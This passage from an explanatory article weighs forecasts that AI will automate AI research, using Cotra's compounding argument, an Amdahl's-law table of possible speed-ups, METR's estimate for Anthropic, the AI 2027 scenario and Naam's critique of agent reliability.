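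Cotra then argues that better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. If this compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the pace doubled. In a crude version of the argument, every further two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would take one year, the two after that six months, then three months, and the whole endless series would be over in two years. If the pace had risen only to 1.4 times the old one, as it did when METR included all developers, the same reasoning would give three and a half years.

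The compounding continues only if AI can take over the work that people still do. Combining Amdahl's law with Cotra's first two steps shows how fast progress could become if AI did everything else instantly:

| Share of researchers' work still at human speed | Highest speed-up of labor | Speed-up of new methods | Overall pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
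| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 5.5 |

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, progress can hardly go faster than the doubling METR has already estimated. Going much faster requires AI to do nearly all of the work, including the parts that are hardest to check. The table leaves out the growing difficulty of new discoveries, which would lower its figures. It also leaves out the possibilities that AI chooses better experiments than people do and that more computing power becomes available for experiments, either of which could raise them.

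*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at work that is hard to verify.

### Forecasts for 2027, 2028 and later

Other forecasts of short timelines make similar assumptions. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last part of the work is no harder to automate than the part before it. If the remaining tasks are the ones with no test, the trend should flatten as it approaches 100%.

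The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes very rapid. Its forecasts rely partly on METR's time horizons, so they assume that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of research, perhaps with a delay. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of the original scenario.

Naam argues that the scenario already greatly overestimates what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths it predicts are 111 times those that agents handle inside OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If research can't speed up much without reliable agents, this suggests that the speedup will come much later than the scenario predicts.

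Both comparisons could be right. Researchers can gain a lot from an agent that fails often, as long as they can easily spot and discard its failures, so the pace at Anthropic could double while agents remained unreliable on long tasks. Under full automation, no person would be there to discard the failures. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate of the current pace.

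OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it reached an earlier goal in September 2026, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated researcher would also have to handle tasks that are not well-defined, on which models did worst in METR's tests. OpenAI also expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

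Some researchers, such as Ege Erdil, expect full automation to take much longer. That could happen even if progress doesn't slow down soon. By the calculation above, progress could stay below three times its old pace for as long as just 5% of researchers' work remained at human speed.
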